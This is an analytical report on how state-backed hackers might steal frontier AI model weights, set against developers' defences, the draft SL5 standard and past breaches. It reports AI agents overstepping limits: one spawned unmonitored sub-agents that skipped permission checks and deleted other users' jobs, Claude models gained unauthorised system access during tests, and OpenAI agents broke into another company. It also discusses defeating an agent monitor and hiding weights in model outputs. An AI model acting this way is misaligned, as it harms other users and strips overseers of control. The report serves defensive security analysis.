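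Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the last stage of a theft, the copying of terabytes of weights. They give defenders more time to notice but don't prevent a break-in. The extra time depends on the limit and the size of the model. Unlike most of the other controls, a bandwidth limit works the same way against an insider, a contractor or an intelligence service, provided the thief can't change the setting or carry out a disk.

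Hardware-protected computing, also called confidential computing, is meant to protect model weights from an intruder who already controls the server. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip, so the server's operating system never has them in readable form. Anthropic's list doesn't include it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. The rankings suggest that these leaders saw plenty of work left to do, though priorities are only indirect evidence of what companies already have.

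Staff vetting is probably the weakest area. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for AI companies to use, and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She cites a Google engineer from China who took more than 500 documents about chip design. Firewalls and hardware keys would not have kept him out, because he already worked there.

Rud.is reports that in the August version, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and redacted the caveats without indicating which six controls they applied to. This makes the list less informative than it looks, because a redacted caveat could be trivial or could describe a way around the control.

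### What has gone wrong so far

In April 2026, workers at companies that label training data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It says the access ran through the supplier's systems and nobody reached the weights or customer data. The workers could ask the model questions but couldn't copy it, though thezvi thinks they might have used the answers for distillation, which means training another model on them.

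Documents have also leaked. In March 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) described documents that revealed the name and some of the abilities of Mythos before its release. A spy can learn from such a leak what is worth stealing, but it is weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to get.

Another incident in the August report is more worrying for weight security, even though no outsider was involved. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring any of them. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted many other users' jobs, apparently by mistake. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but it admits that its monitoring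 of AI use still doesn't cover all employees or everything that happens on such clusters.

A thief would be careful not to delete anything. The missing records covered only AI use, so ordinary security logs might still have revealed a human intruder or a large outgoing transfer. But the case shows that a person or an AI could work in a sensitive part of the network without the intended oversight.

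Controls can also be off without anyone realising. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's traffic from data-labelling suppliers for eleven months, ending in April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log that would have recorded what they caught. These filters don't protect model weights, but if one important control can fail unnoticed for most of a year, so could a bandwidth limit or an approval rule.

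Two further cases involved developers' AI models breaking into outside systems, rather than hackers breaking into the developers' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after a supplier's set-up mistake left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation.

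Both cases raise the possibility that a model could become an insider, with access that no outside hacker has. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar of Texas complained that Anthropic hadn't said which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer also matters for theft, because a hacker who could instruct such a model might not need an employee's account.

Anthropic doesn't report losing any model weights in its own incidents. Its failures were mostly in supervision and at suppliers, and it tends to judge them harshly. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its security and other processes, and that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

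### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), the SL5 Task Force's first draft standard, sets out what RAND's highest security level would require in practice. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The draft drew on about 100 technical experts, including security engineers from frontier developers. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA.

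The central idea is to disconnect the whole model development network from the internet. Inside that network, the weights would sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only software that the developer had tested and digitally signed could run there, and researchers couldn't write and run code interactively. Hardware would cap how much data could leave an enclave, even if nobody noticed the theft. People would have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted drives.

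Anthropic's practice in 2026 is some way from this.

| | Anthropic | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Separate zones for systems of different sensitivity | No connection to any outside network |
| Outgoing data | Limits set in the network | A fixed cap that hardware enforces |
| Software near the weights | A list of approved programs for employee devices | Only tested and signed code inside the enclave |
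| Access to weights | A second employee approves | Two people approve, at least one from the most strictly vetted tier |
| Buildings | Goal for data-centre security added in October 2026 | Shielded rooms without ordinary windows, double-door entry, no wireless devices |
| Insiders with access | Out of scope | Five tiers of vetting, with close monitoring at the top |

The table compares a working company with a plan that nobody has carried out. Some of the plan may be impossible for now. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips don't fully meet their requirements. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to protect the weights in memory, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips can withstand someone with physical access. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, or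 whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. Without secure links, training one model across several distant sites may not be feasible.

A disconnected network can't serve customers over the internet in the usual way. The draft is mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research and would get most of a model's value from using it internally. A company could in principle keep its best model at SL5 and sell a weaker one from ordinary data centres, but the weaker model's weights would then be about as easy to steal as they are today.

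Timing is a bigger problem than any single requirement. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, Anthropic says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it aims to broadly harden its systems by July 2027. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had concentrated on how much the isolation would slow down work and had not built the physical security to match. If these dates hold, developers could build the models most worth stealing well before they have the defences meant to protect them.

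Anthropic postponed the isolation project by several months to speed up its general hardening, which it thought would improve safety more. That was probably sensible if the most likely intruders are criminals and contractors looking for an easy way in, since ordinary weaknesses help them most. General hardening does less against the MSS or the PLA, which could attack the same few servers for years.

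Anthropic's published commitments have also become more flexible. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The February 2026 version of the policy relies on published goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic can revise the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it failed to meet them.

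### Who can check?

Developers have good reason not to publish a full description of their defences, because it would show the MSS which controls to avoid and save it months of reconnaissance. Anthropic gives this as one reason for redacting its roadmap. The unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board and an oversight trust, so it is not closely held, but this is still far safer than publishing it.

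Outsiders have to take most security claims on trust, but they can examine what companies promise. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

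The 34% covers more than security. Preventing theft is part of only one of the four areas scored, alongside matters such as how a company identifies risks and who makes decisions. The scores also rate written commitments, which the paper acknowledges may differ from practice, so a developer with excellent engineers but a vague policy would score badly. The scores are better evidence about accountability than about security. Seven of the twelve companies got zero for involving internal auditors, which means that under their written policies, nobody inside those companies has the job of independently checking whether the promises are kept.

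Outsiders learn much more when a company lets them in. A staff member of METR, an independent AI evaluation group, spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by the time of the August report, according to rud.is. The test did not cover the security of model weights, but the same approach would work there too, with a trusted outsider seeing the details and publishing only a conclusion.

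Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly calls for every frontier developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better ways to audit AI companies seventh in importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

Outside audits may be coming. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know which standards the auditors must apply.

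How much the audits will reveal about weight security depends on those standards. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of overseeing developers' security and rated the voluntary ones lowest, mainly because companies can decline to take part and tend to get lenient rules. They thought only legally binding standards were likely to produce defences against states. The binding regime they describe includes government teams that try to break in. Testing matters because an auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had biological-weapons filters could have missed that they were off for eleven months. Similarly, an auditor who confirmed that a developer had a bandwidth limit, but didn't try to copy something large, could miss that the limit wasn't working.

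## What would stealing frontier weights require?

To steal a frontier model's weights, a hacker has to break into the developer's network, reach the systems that hold the weights, gain permission to read them, and copy them out before anyone stops the theft. Chinese contractors have repeatedly broken into networks, but there is much less evidence that they can complete the later steps.

RAND lists 38 routes, in nine categories, that could help a thief steal model weights. The last column gives a rough judgement based on the cases described so far.

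| Category | Routes | Example | What contractors have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting an unpatched flaw | A great deal, including some zero-days |
| Compromising logins | 4 | Phishing | A great deal |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind a login | Flaws in VPN gateways, but no broken encryption |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy | Little |
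| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation | Nothing known; the accused distillers are AI companies |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps | Telecom interception, with an unclear share of the work |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device | Little beyond equipment in i-Soon's brochures |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier | Some, if Yin Kecheng did what US officials allege |
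| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Almost nothing |

Experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was at each operational capacity. Eight routes scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so probably only operations with resources similar to a state's could use them. RAND's descriptions suggest that these are routes such as breaking widely used encryption, which it expects only a few states to be able to do, or relying on access to zero-days in bulk, which it links to capable states. A contractor could use those zero-days if the MSS shared them.

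That leaves up to 30 routes that an OC3 team might manage, but this number overstates how easy it is to steal from a frontier developer, because the experts were mostly asked to imagine an average technology company at SL1 and to score the most capable attacker in each category.

Frontier developers are better defended than that, though perhaps not well enough to stop every OC3 team. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic disputed this, saying RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. If the reviews are right, a good contractor that concentrated on one of these companies would have some chance of stealing its weights, because SL3 is the level meant to stop such a contractor.

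### Getting in

An intruder needs to find only one of the thousands of possible ways into a large company. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September 2026 that three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. The team was closer to OC2 than to OC3, at least in size.

A team that can't find a zero-day may be able to buy one. In 2024 RAND put the price of a zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the product it affects. An OC3 operation with $1 million could afford several of the cheap ones but none of the most expensive.

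Contractors clearly have the skill for this stage. i-Soon got into mailboxes by phishing, and QTFY has used zero-days and exploited new flaws within weeks. But the first machine an intruder controls may be worthless. When RAND scored the routes, it didn't count attacks that only gave the intruder a random company device with no useful permissions.

### Reaching the systems that hold the weights

The intruder next has to map the network and move into a part that handles weights, of which there may be several. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public service, and any outside organisation that runs its own copy. The intruder can target the least protected one, since the weights are equally useful wherever they come from.

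RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An intruder with one zero-day might get through one layer and then need another way through the next. QTFY's three Ivanti zero-days were all in one product, so they would probably have breached only one layer. The state's stockpile matters because, in RAND's view, monitoring software and a modest number of layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days but may fail against one with fifty.

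There is some evidence that contractors can move around inside a network. QTFY used stolen passwords to keep its access, and Salt Typhoon crossed from one telecom network to another through trusted connections, although it isn't clear which company's staff, if any, did that. The skill may not transfer easily to AI developers, which run much of their work through cloud accounts and logins that expire quickly. A team that knows carriers' routers well would have a lot to learn.

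### Getting permission to read them

An attacker who reaches the right part of the network may still be unable to read the weights with an ordinary account. Almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the developer's own staff, needs only its answers. RAND therefore recommends that authorised people work with weights only through restricted software that makes copying difficult.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Several also told RAND that even in systems with many layers of protection, a few people, perhaps in the legal department or the team that keeps the servers running, may have emergency access that bypasses the normal controls.

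No public case shows a contractor getting past restrictions like these. i-Soon's hackers rarely needed to, because a hacker who takes over an email account can read everything in it. The Treasury breach comes closer, since the stolen BeyondTrust key gave the intruders access to many computers at once, but they took unclassified documents from workstations, and Yin's role is uncertain.

### Copying out terabytes

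Developers don't usually publish the size of their best models, so this example uses a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy them is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection in bits per second.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Chance of staying undiscovered until the copy is complete |
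|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 99.8% |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 98% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 83% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 16% |

The last column assumes, for illustration, that the defenders have a 1% chance of discovering the intruder each day. A very fast transfer is more conspicuous than a slow one, so the top rows understate the thief's risk of discovery. Still, transfer speed makes a large difference. At 1 gigabit per second, the theft could be over before the night shift has looked into the first alert, whereas at 1 megabit per second the thief has to stay hidden for six months, in addition to the time already spent reaching the weights.

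A thief could shorten all these times by taking a compressed version of the model. Developers can often store each parameter in one byte or less with little loss of quality, and a file half the size takes half as long to transfer.

RAND describes a "heated debate" over bandwidth limits, which some experts called incredibly useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the difficulty is that servers that answer customers must send out a lot of data. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows only about 11 gigabytes a day, whereas a company that runs models for the public often moves hundreds of gigabytes. The tightest limits therefore suit systems that store or train models better than systems that serve customers.

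Contractors may already have handled this much data. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that a spreadsheet in i-Soon's leaked files lists 3 terabytes of call logs from the South Korean carrier LG U Plus, 1.5 times the size of the model in the table. The spreadsheet doesn't show how long the copying took or whether i-Soon did it. A phone company also sends out huge amounts of data daily and may have had no reason to watch for a few terabytes more. So a contractor could probably handle this much data, but getting it past a limit set specifically to stop it would be new.

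### Hiding the weights in the model's answers

An intruder who controls a server that runs the model could also hide pieces of the weights in the server's answers to customers. The text would look normal, but the choice of words would encode the weights. A limit on total traffic does little to stop this, because the server has to send answers anyway.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect weights being smuggled out in a model's answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server can therefore rerun a sample of answers with the same seeds and check whether the model would have produced those tokens. Tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic sometimes change a token, so the check has to allow for some mismatches.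 A thief can still hide information, but only within that margin.

On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 2-terabyte model would take more than 400 days. A thief with a 1% chance of being discovered each day would have about a 2% chance of going undetected for that long.

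The protection is weaker for a popular service. If the service sends out ten terabytes of answers a day, an attacker could get the 2-terabyte model past the same check in about 40 days. The largest model tested had only about 3% as many parameters as the one in this example. The paper puts the false alarm rate at under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a difference that would matter greatly to a company checking billions of outputs. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, but that doesn't mean Anthropic uses the method.

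Nothing in the contractors' public record resembles this kind of theft. It would require control of the servers that run the model, a good understanding of how the model generates text, and a way to collect its answers. A contractor that reached the servers would probably try an ordinary transfer first.

### Staying unnoticed

Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, so a security team has time to intervene. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. A good defence slows theft down, ideally to the point where it takes months or years.

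The Treasury intruders may have had access for about three months. At 1 megabit per second, they could have copied only half of the 2-terabyte model in that time, and half a model is of little use. Salt Typhoon spent three years in one victim's equipment, which would have been more than enough time to copy the whole model. But hiding in a router that nobody monitors is easier than hiding on a server designed to be monitored, and someone stealing a model has to generate steady outgoing traffic the whole time.

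Slow copying would also strain a contractor's budget. RAND assumes that an OC3 operation lasts several months in total, and 185 days of copying could use up all of that time. It assumes a year for an OC4 operation, but a contractor would probably need a ministry to fund an operation that long.

### Can volume replace skill?

The contractor market supplies many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This formula gives the earlier figure of 64% for fifty attempts.

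Now suppose that every attempt has to pass the same barrier, such as a bandwidth limit, and that there is a 90% chance that the barrier stops all of them. The overall chance of success can't exceed 10%, however many teams try. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success when the barrier is faulty, a single attempt still has a 2% chance overall, which makes the two cases comparable.

| Number of attempts | Independent | One shared barrier |
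|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% |

When all attempts face the same barrier, nearly all the benefit of making many comes from the first ten or so. Theft of model weights looks more like the right-hand column than the middle one, because a developer's many entrances all lead to the same few servers, approval rules and limits on outgoing data.

The 10% ceiling depends on the barrier staying the same, which it won't over several years. Companies change their systems, and sometimes a control fails without anyone realising, as Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did for eleven months. If there were a separate 10% chance each year that a crucial control was down, there would be a 27% chance of at least one such failure during a three-year campaign. The attacker would also have to notice the failure and have enough access to exploit it. That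 favours a patient team that already has access over many firms that each try once and move on.

Volume can still help a state that has a good team of its own. Suppose the team has a 10% chance of obtaining an employee's account by itself, and a 5% chance of getting from that account to the weights. Its overall chance is 0.5%. If contractors could always supply an account, the team's chance would rise tenfold to 5%, even if the contractors got no further than the accounts. In practice the gain would be smaller, because every failed attempt gives the developer a warning and perhaps a sample of the attackers' tools.

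### Suppliers and home computers

Attacking many targets should work best against suppliers, because each has its own defences and a strong one doesn't protect the others. Hackers have broken into many companies that serve AI developers or their customers, but in most cases they got something other than weights.

The closest case involved Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026 it found that someone was misusing its internal logins. The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Later that month intruders got in again through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, so Fireworks' security also depended on its supplier's.

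Fireworks sells access to open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the incomplete models were probably versions that customers had adapted. A frontier developer would have no reason to keep its best private model there. But the breach shows that a company running models for others can lose weights to ordinary criminals. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known group that hacks for money, which would normally put the group at OC3 or below.

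The intruders also accessed data belonging to some of Fireworks' customers, though none of it would help anyone steal a model. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they got chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, a maker of office software. At Uber they read driver's licence data without setting off the company's alerts.

The incident at Cursor, which makes tools for programmers, is more relevant. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), someone used a key that Cursor had given Fireworks to open stored records of coding sessions. Logins in those records led to a tampered extension for Anthropic's Claude Code, which Cursor's servers distributed for about 11 hours. AI researchers use tools like this every day, so a tampered one could give an intruder access to the computer of someone who works with weights. But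 the extension would have had to reach such a person within those 11 hours, and the intruder would still have had to get past the remaining controls.

Data-labelling firms are a poor route to weights because they don't need copies of them. They may have project documents and sometimes access to unreleased models, as with Mythos Preview. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large labelling company, had left thousands of pages about projects for clients such as Meta and Google open to anyone with the link. Such documents are more useful for learning how a developer trains its models than for stealing weights.

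Other suppliers hold even less. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that a breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company, had exposed the names and email addresses of some people who used its API. Attackers could use such a list to phish OpenAI's customers, but those customers can't read its weights. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached some internal datasets and several logins, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but closed frontier models are not normally on its platform.

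One supplier may serve several developers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at all three developers to a single testing company. Those incidents were about containing AI models during tests, and nobody stole weights. But a thief who broke into such a company might find a route to all three developers. The company's security is therefore another shared barrier, because a thief who can't get past it reaches none of the three by that route.

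Among a developer's suppliers, the big cloud companies that offer frontier models would provide the most direct route to the weights if breached, because a server needs a model's weights in some form to run it. These companies are also among the best defended in the world, so a contractor that can't break into Anthropic may not be able to break into them either.

Attackers can get in more easily through employees' own computers. The old flaw that led to the LastPass breach was in media software on an employee's home computer. According to RAND, the intruders used it to record what the employee typed and get a password that opened sensitive company material. In a similar case in 2026, someone at a small AI supplier reportedly ran a script for the game Roblox that contained malware. *Vercel Confirms Security Incident Originating from Third-Party AI Tool Compromise* traces a breach at Vercel,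 a web hosting company, to that mistake.

A contractor could try this against thousands of people at little cost, and i-Soon's written phishing rules show that the company knew how to work patiently on a single target. A password stolen from a home computer shouldn't be enough to get in if the developer admits only approved devices. The danger is much greater if researchers keep weights on their laptops, as some did in 2025, because a thief could then bypass the protected network.

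### Recruiting an insider

The clearest known losses of valuable weights came from people with legitimate access, not from hackers. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. In 2024 the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

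A thief who recruited an employee might not have to break in, find the weights or get permission to read them, but the employee would still have to copy them. Two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a developer that limits its network traffic also has to control who can connect drives to which computers.

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to recruiting employees. If 1,000 employees could each reach the weights, and each had a 0.1% chance of agreeing to steal them, the chance that at least one would agree is 63%. With 30 employees, it is 3%. Independence is a more reasonable assumption here than it was for hacking, because knowing whether one employee would agree does little to predict whether another would. However, an employee who refuses may report the approach, so a spy can't make many before the company finds out. The calculation helps explain why some of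 RAND's experts wanted so few people to have access.

Insiders are even more useful for stealing research ideas. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats to such ideas as highly feasible at every capacity from OC1 to OC5. These ratings are high partly because employees can give ideas away by accident, so the ratings don't carry over to weights.

AI developers are taking precautions against spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in a filing for investors that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, and warns that states could pressure staff after they join. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that monitor its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. The article also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. The filing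 doesn't identify who sent the applicants, and these precautions don't show that China has recruited anyone.

There is almost no evidence that Chinese hacking contractors recruit employees of foreign companies. Recruitment requires people who can travel under a cover story, spend months getting to know a target, and make credible threats or offers of money. An intelligence service has such people. It can also pressure the target's relatives in China, which a private company can't lawfully do. A contractor would most likely help choose whom to approach, by reading stolen emails and call records for signs of debt, resentment or family trouble.

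US prosecutors described a combination of the two methods in 2018, when they charged officers of the MSS's Jiangsu branch, several hackers and two employees of a French aerospace company. They said one employee at the company's Suzhou office had put malware on its computers for the officers. The other, the office's head of IT and security, allegedly warned the officers when investigators told the company about the malware, so that the hackers could cover their tracks. At an AI developer, a warning like that could help hackers carry out a slow theft as much as their initial access did.

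## Have Chinese groups broken into comparably defended companies?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese contractor or intelligence service is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. The known break-ins at AI developers exposed less sensitive information than model weights. In 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw design details of its AI systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. OpenAI reportedly believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

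The Hacktron researchers got further in July 2026. Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that they took over two employee accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that they reached OpenAI's internal code and left a harmless proposed change as proof. Harjas concludes that a state's hackers could easily steal the developers' secrets. That is fair for code, but there is no public sign that the researchers reached any weights.

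The next best evidence comes from other companies that had security staff and something valuable to guard. Nobody has published a RAND rating for any of them, so "comparably defended" is a judgement. But a company doesn't need very strong defences to be comparable if OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, thinks they need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Chinese groups have exploited all three kinds of gap at other technology companies.

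| Target | Way in | Time inside | Taken | What held | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Browser zero-day | Not public | Intellectual property, reportedly including login software | Contents of activists' email | Unknown |
| Piriform, maker of CCleaner, 2017 | Remote-control program on a developer's computer | About six months | Control of the software's updates | No known final-stage malware at the large companies targeted | Chengdu 404 suspected |
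| Microsoft, 2021 and 2023 | An engineer's laptop in 2021; theft of the key unexplained | About four months in 2021; at least six weeks in some mailboxes in 2023 | A signing key and about 60,000 State Department emails | No sign of a breach of the signing system | Unknown |
| F5, disclosed 2025 | Reportedly F5's own product, left exposed | Reportedly since late 2023 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | No sign of tampering with products | Unknown |
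| SentinelOne, 2024 to 2025 | Scanning, and a breached supplier | None known | Nothing known | The company's own systems, by its account | Suspected for part of the activity |

### Google and its source code

According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the company discovered in mid-December 2009 that attackers from China had stolen some of its intellectual property. The same campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, targeted at least twenty other large companies. The attackers used a zero-day in Internet Explorer, so an employee only had to open a malicious web page for the attack to work.

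The attackers then went looking for source code. George Kurtz, then chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, said they broke into the computers of employees with privileged access and often attacked the software that stores and tracks source code, eWeek reported. He believed they had got into at least 30 companies and perhaps as many as 100. A colleague said these code stores had been wide open because nobody had thought to protect them. AI developers in 2026 know that their weights are a target, so the same approach would probably be harder now than it was in 2009.

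Google did not say what the attackers took. Index on Censorship cites a New York Times report that one target was Gaia, the program that let employees and users log in to Google's services. The attackers don't seem to have got any users' passwords. Google thought they mainly wanted the email of Chinese human rights activists, but they got into only two Gmail accounts and saw little more than subject lines and the dates the accounts were created.

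Google also found that other people had been routinely reading the email of dozens of activists without breaking into Google. They had probably used phishing or malware on the activists' own computers. These methods got the messages that a zero-day attack on Google had failed to get, and i-Soon usually relied on them too. They would be much less useful for stealing model weights, because customers don't have copies of the weights.

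No one has publicly tied the attack to a contractor. According to a leaked US diplomatic cable, a Chinese source said that government operatives, security experts and "Internet outlaws" recruited by the government had carried it out. If the source was right, freelancers took part in one of the most successful Chinese intrusions of its time. But this is a single second-hand claim, with no details of what the freelancers did.

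### CCleaner and Chengdu 404

Contractors have a clearer connection to supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through something it buys or downloads. Security companies use the name APT41 for a Chinese group known for these attacks. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged three men from the contractor Chengdu 404 and two other Chinese hackers over intrusions attributed to the group at more than 100 companies and other organisations. The prosecutors said the hackers had altered software makers' code to break into their customers. One of the Chengdu 404 men had allegedly boasted that his ties to the MSS would protect him.

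The best example of the technique is the attack on CCleaner, a popular computer-cleaning program made by the British company Piriform. In March 2017, intruders logged in to a Piriform developer's computer through a remote-control program, seemingly with a password they already had. Over the next five months they reached the machines that build CCleaner and added a backdoor. In August, Piriform unknowingly sent the altered version to its customers with a valid digital signature. About 2.27 million computers installed it before an outside security company noticed in September.

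About 1.65 million of these computers contacted the attackers' server, which checked each one against a list of large technology and telecom companies that included Intel, Samsung, Sony, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The server sent a second piece of malware to only 40 of them. It is unusual for such a large attack to have so few targets, but this case suggests that mass hacking doesn't always end in indiscriminate theft.

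For an AI developer, this is probably the most worrying publicly known incident with a suspected link to a contractor. Firewalls and a list of approved software might not have stopped it, because employees deliberately downloaded the program from its real maker.

What the attackers got from the 40 machines is not public. Investigators found ShadowPad, the malware that i-Soon later resold, on Piriform's own computers. They suspected that the attackers meant to install it at the large companies as a third stage, but found no evidence that this had happened. The attackers may have run out of time, since the second stage had been going out for only about a month. The attack is therefore good evidence that the group could get code onto a computer inside a major technology company, but it doesn't show what the group could do from there.

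The evidence linking the CCleaner attack to Chengdu 404 is also incomplete. Security researchers connect the attack to APT41 through shared code and tools, but the Justice Department described the supply-chain attacks only in general terms when it announced the charges and did not mention CCleaner. APT41 probably includes people who did not work for Chengdu 404, so someone outside the company may have carried out the attack.

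### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to an email account, Microsoft's servers issue a token, a digital pass that shows who the person is. The servers sign each token with a secret key so that other systems can tell it is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people's accounts.

In May 2023 a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began breaking into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service, using a Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials. It read the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for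 companies and governments too. In principle the group could have opened almost any mailbox on the service.

Microsoft does not know how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had most likely leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. It soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. It found no sign that anyone had broken into the signing system.

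The best lead is an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a mobile network company, and gave one of its engineers a login to Microsoft's corporate network. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already taken over the engineer's laptop. Between April and August 2021 the group used that access to look through internal documents about cloud management and identity systems. Microsoft thinks this intrusion is connected to the later one, but has no direct evidence. Avast, a security company, made a similar mistake when it bought Piriform in July 2017, because intruders were already inside Piriform's systems. Even a well-defended AI developer could let intruders in by buying a start-up that has already been compromised.

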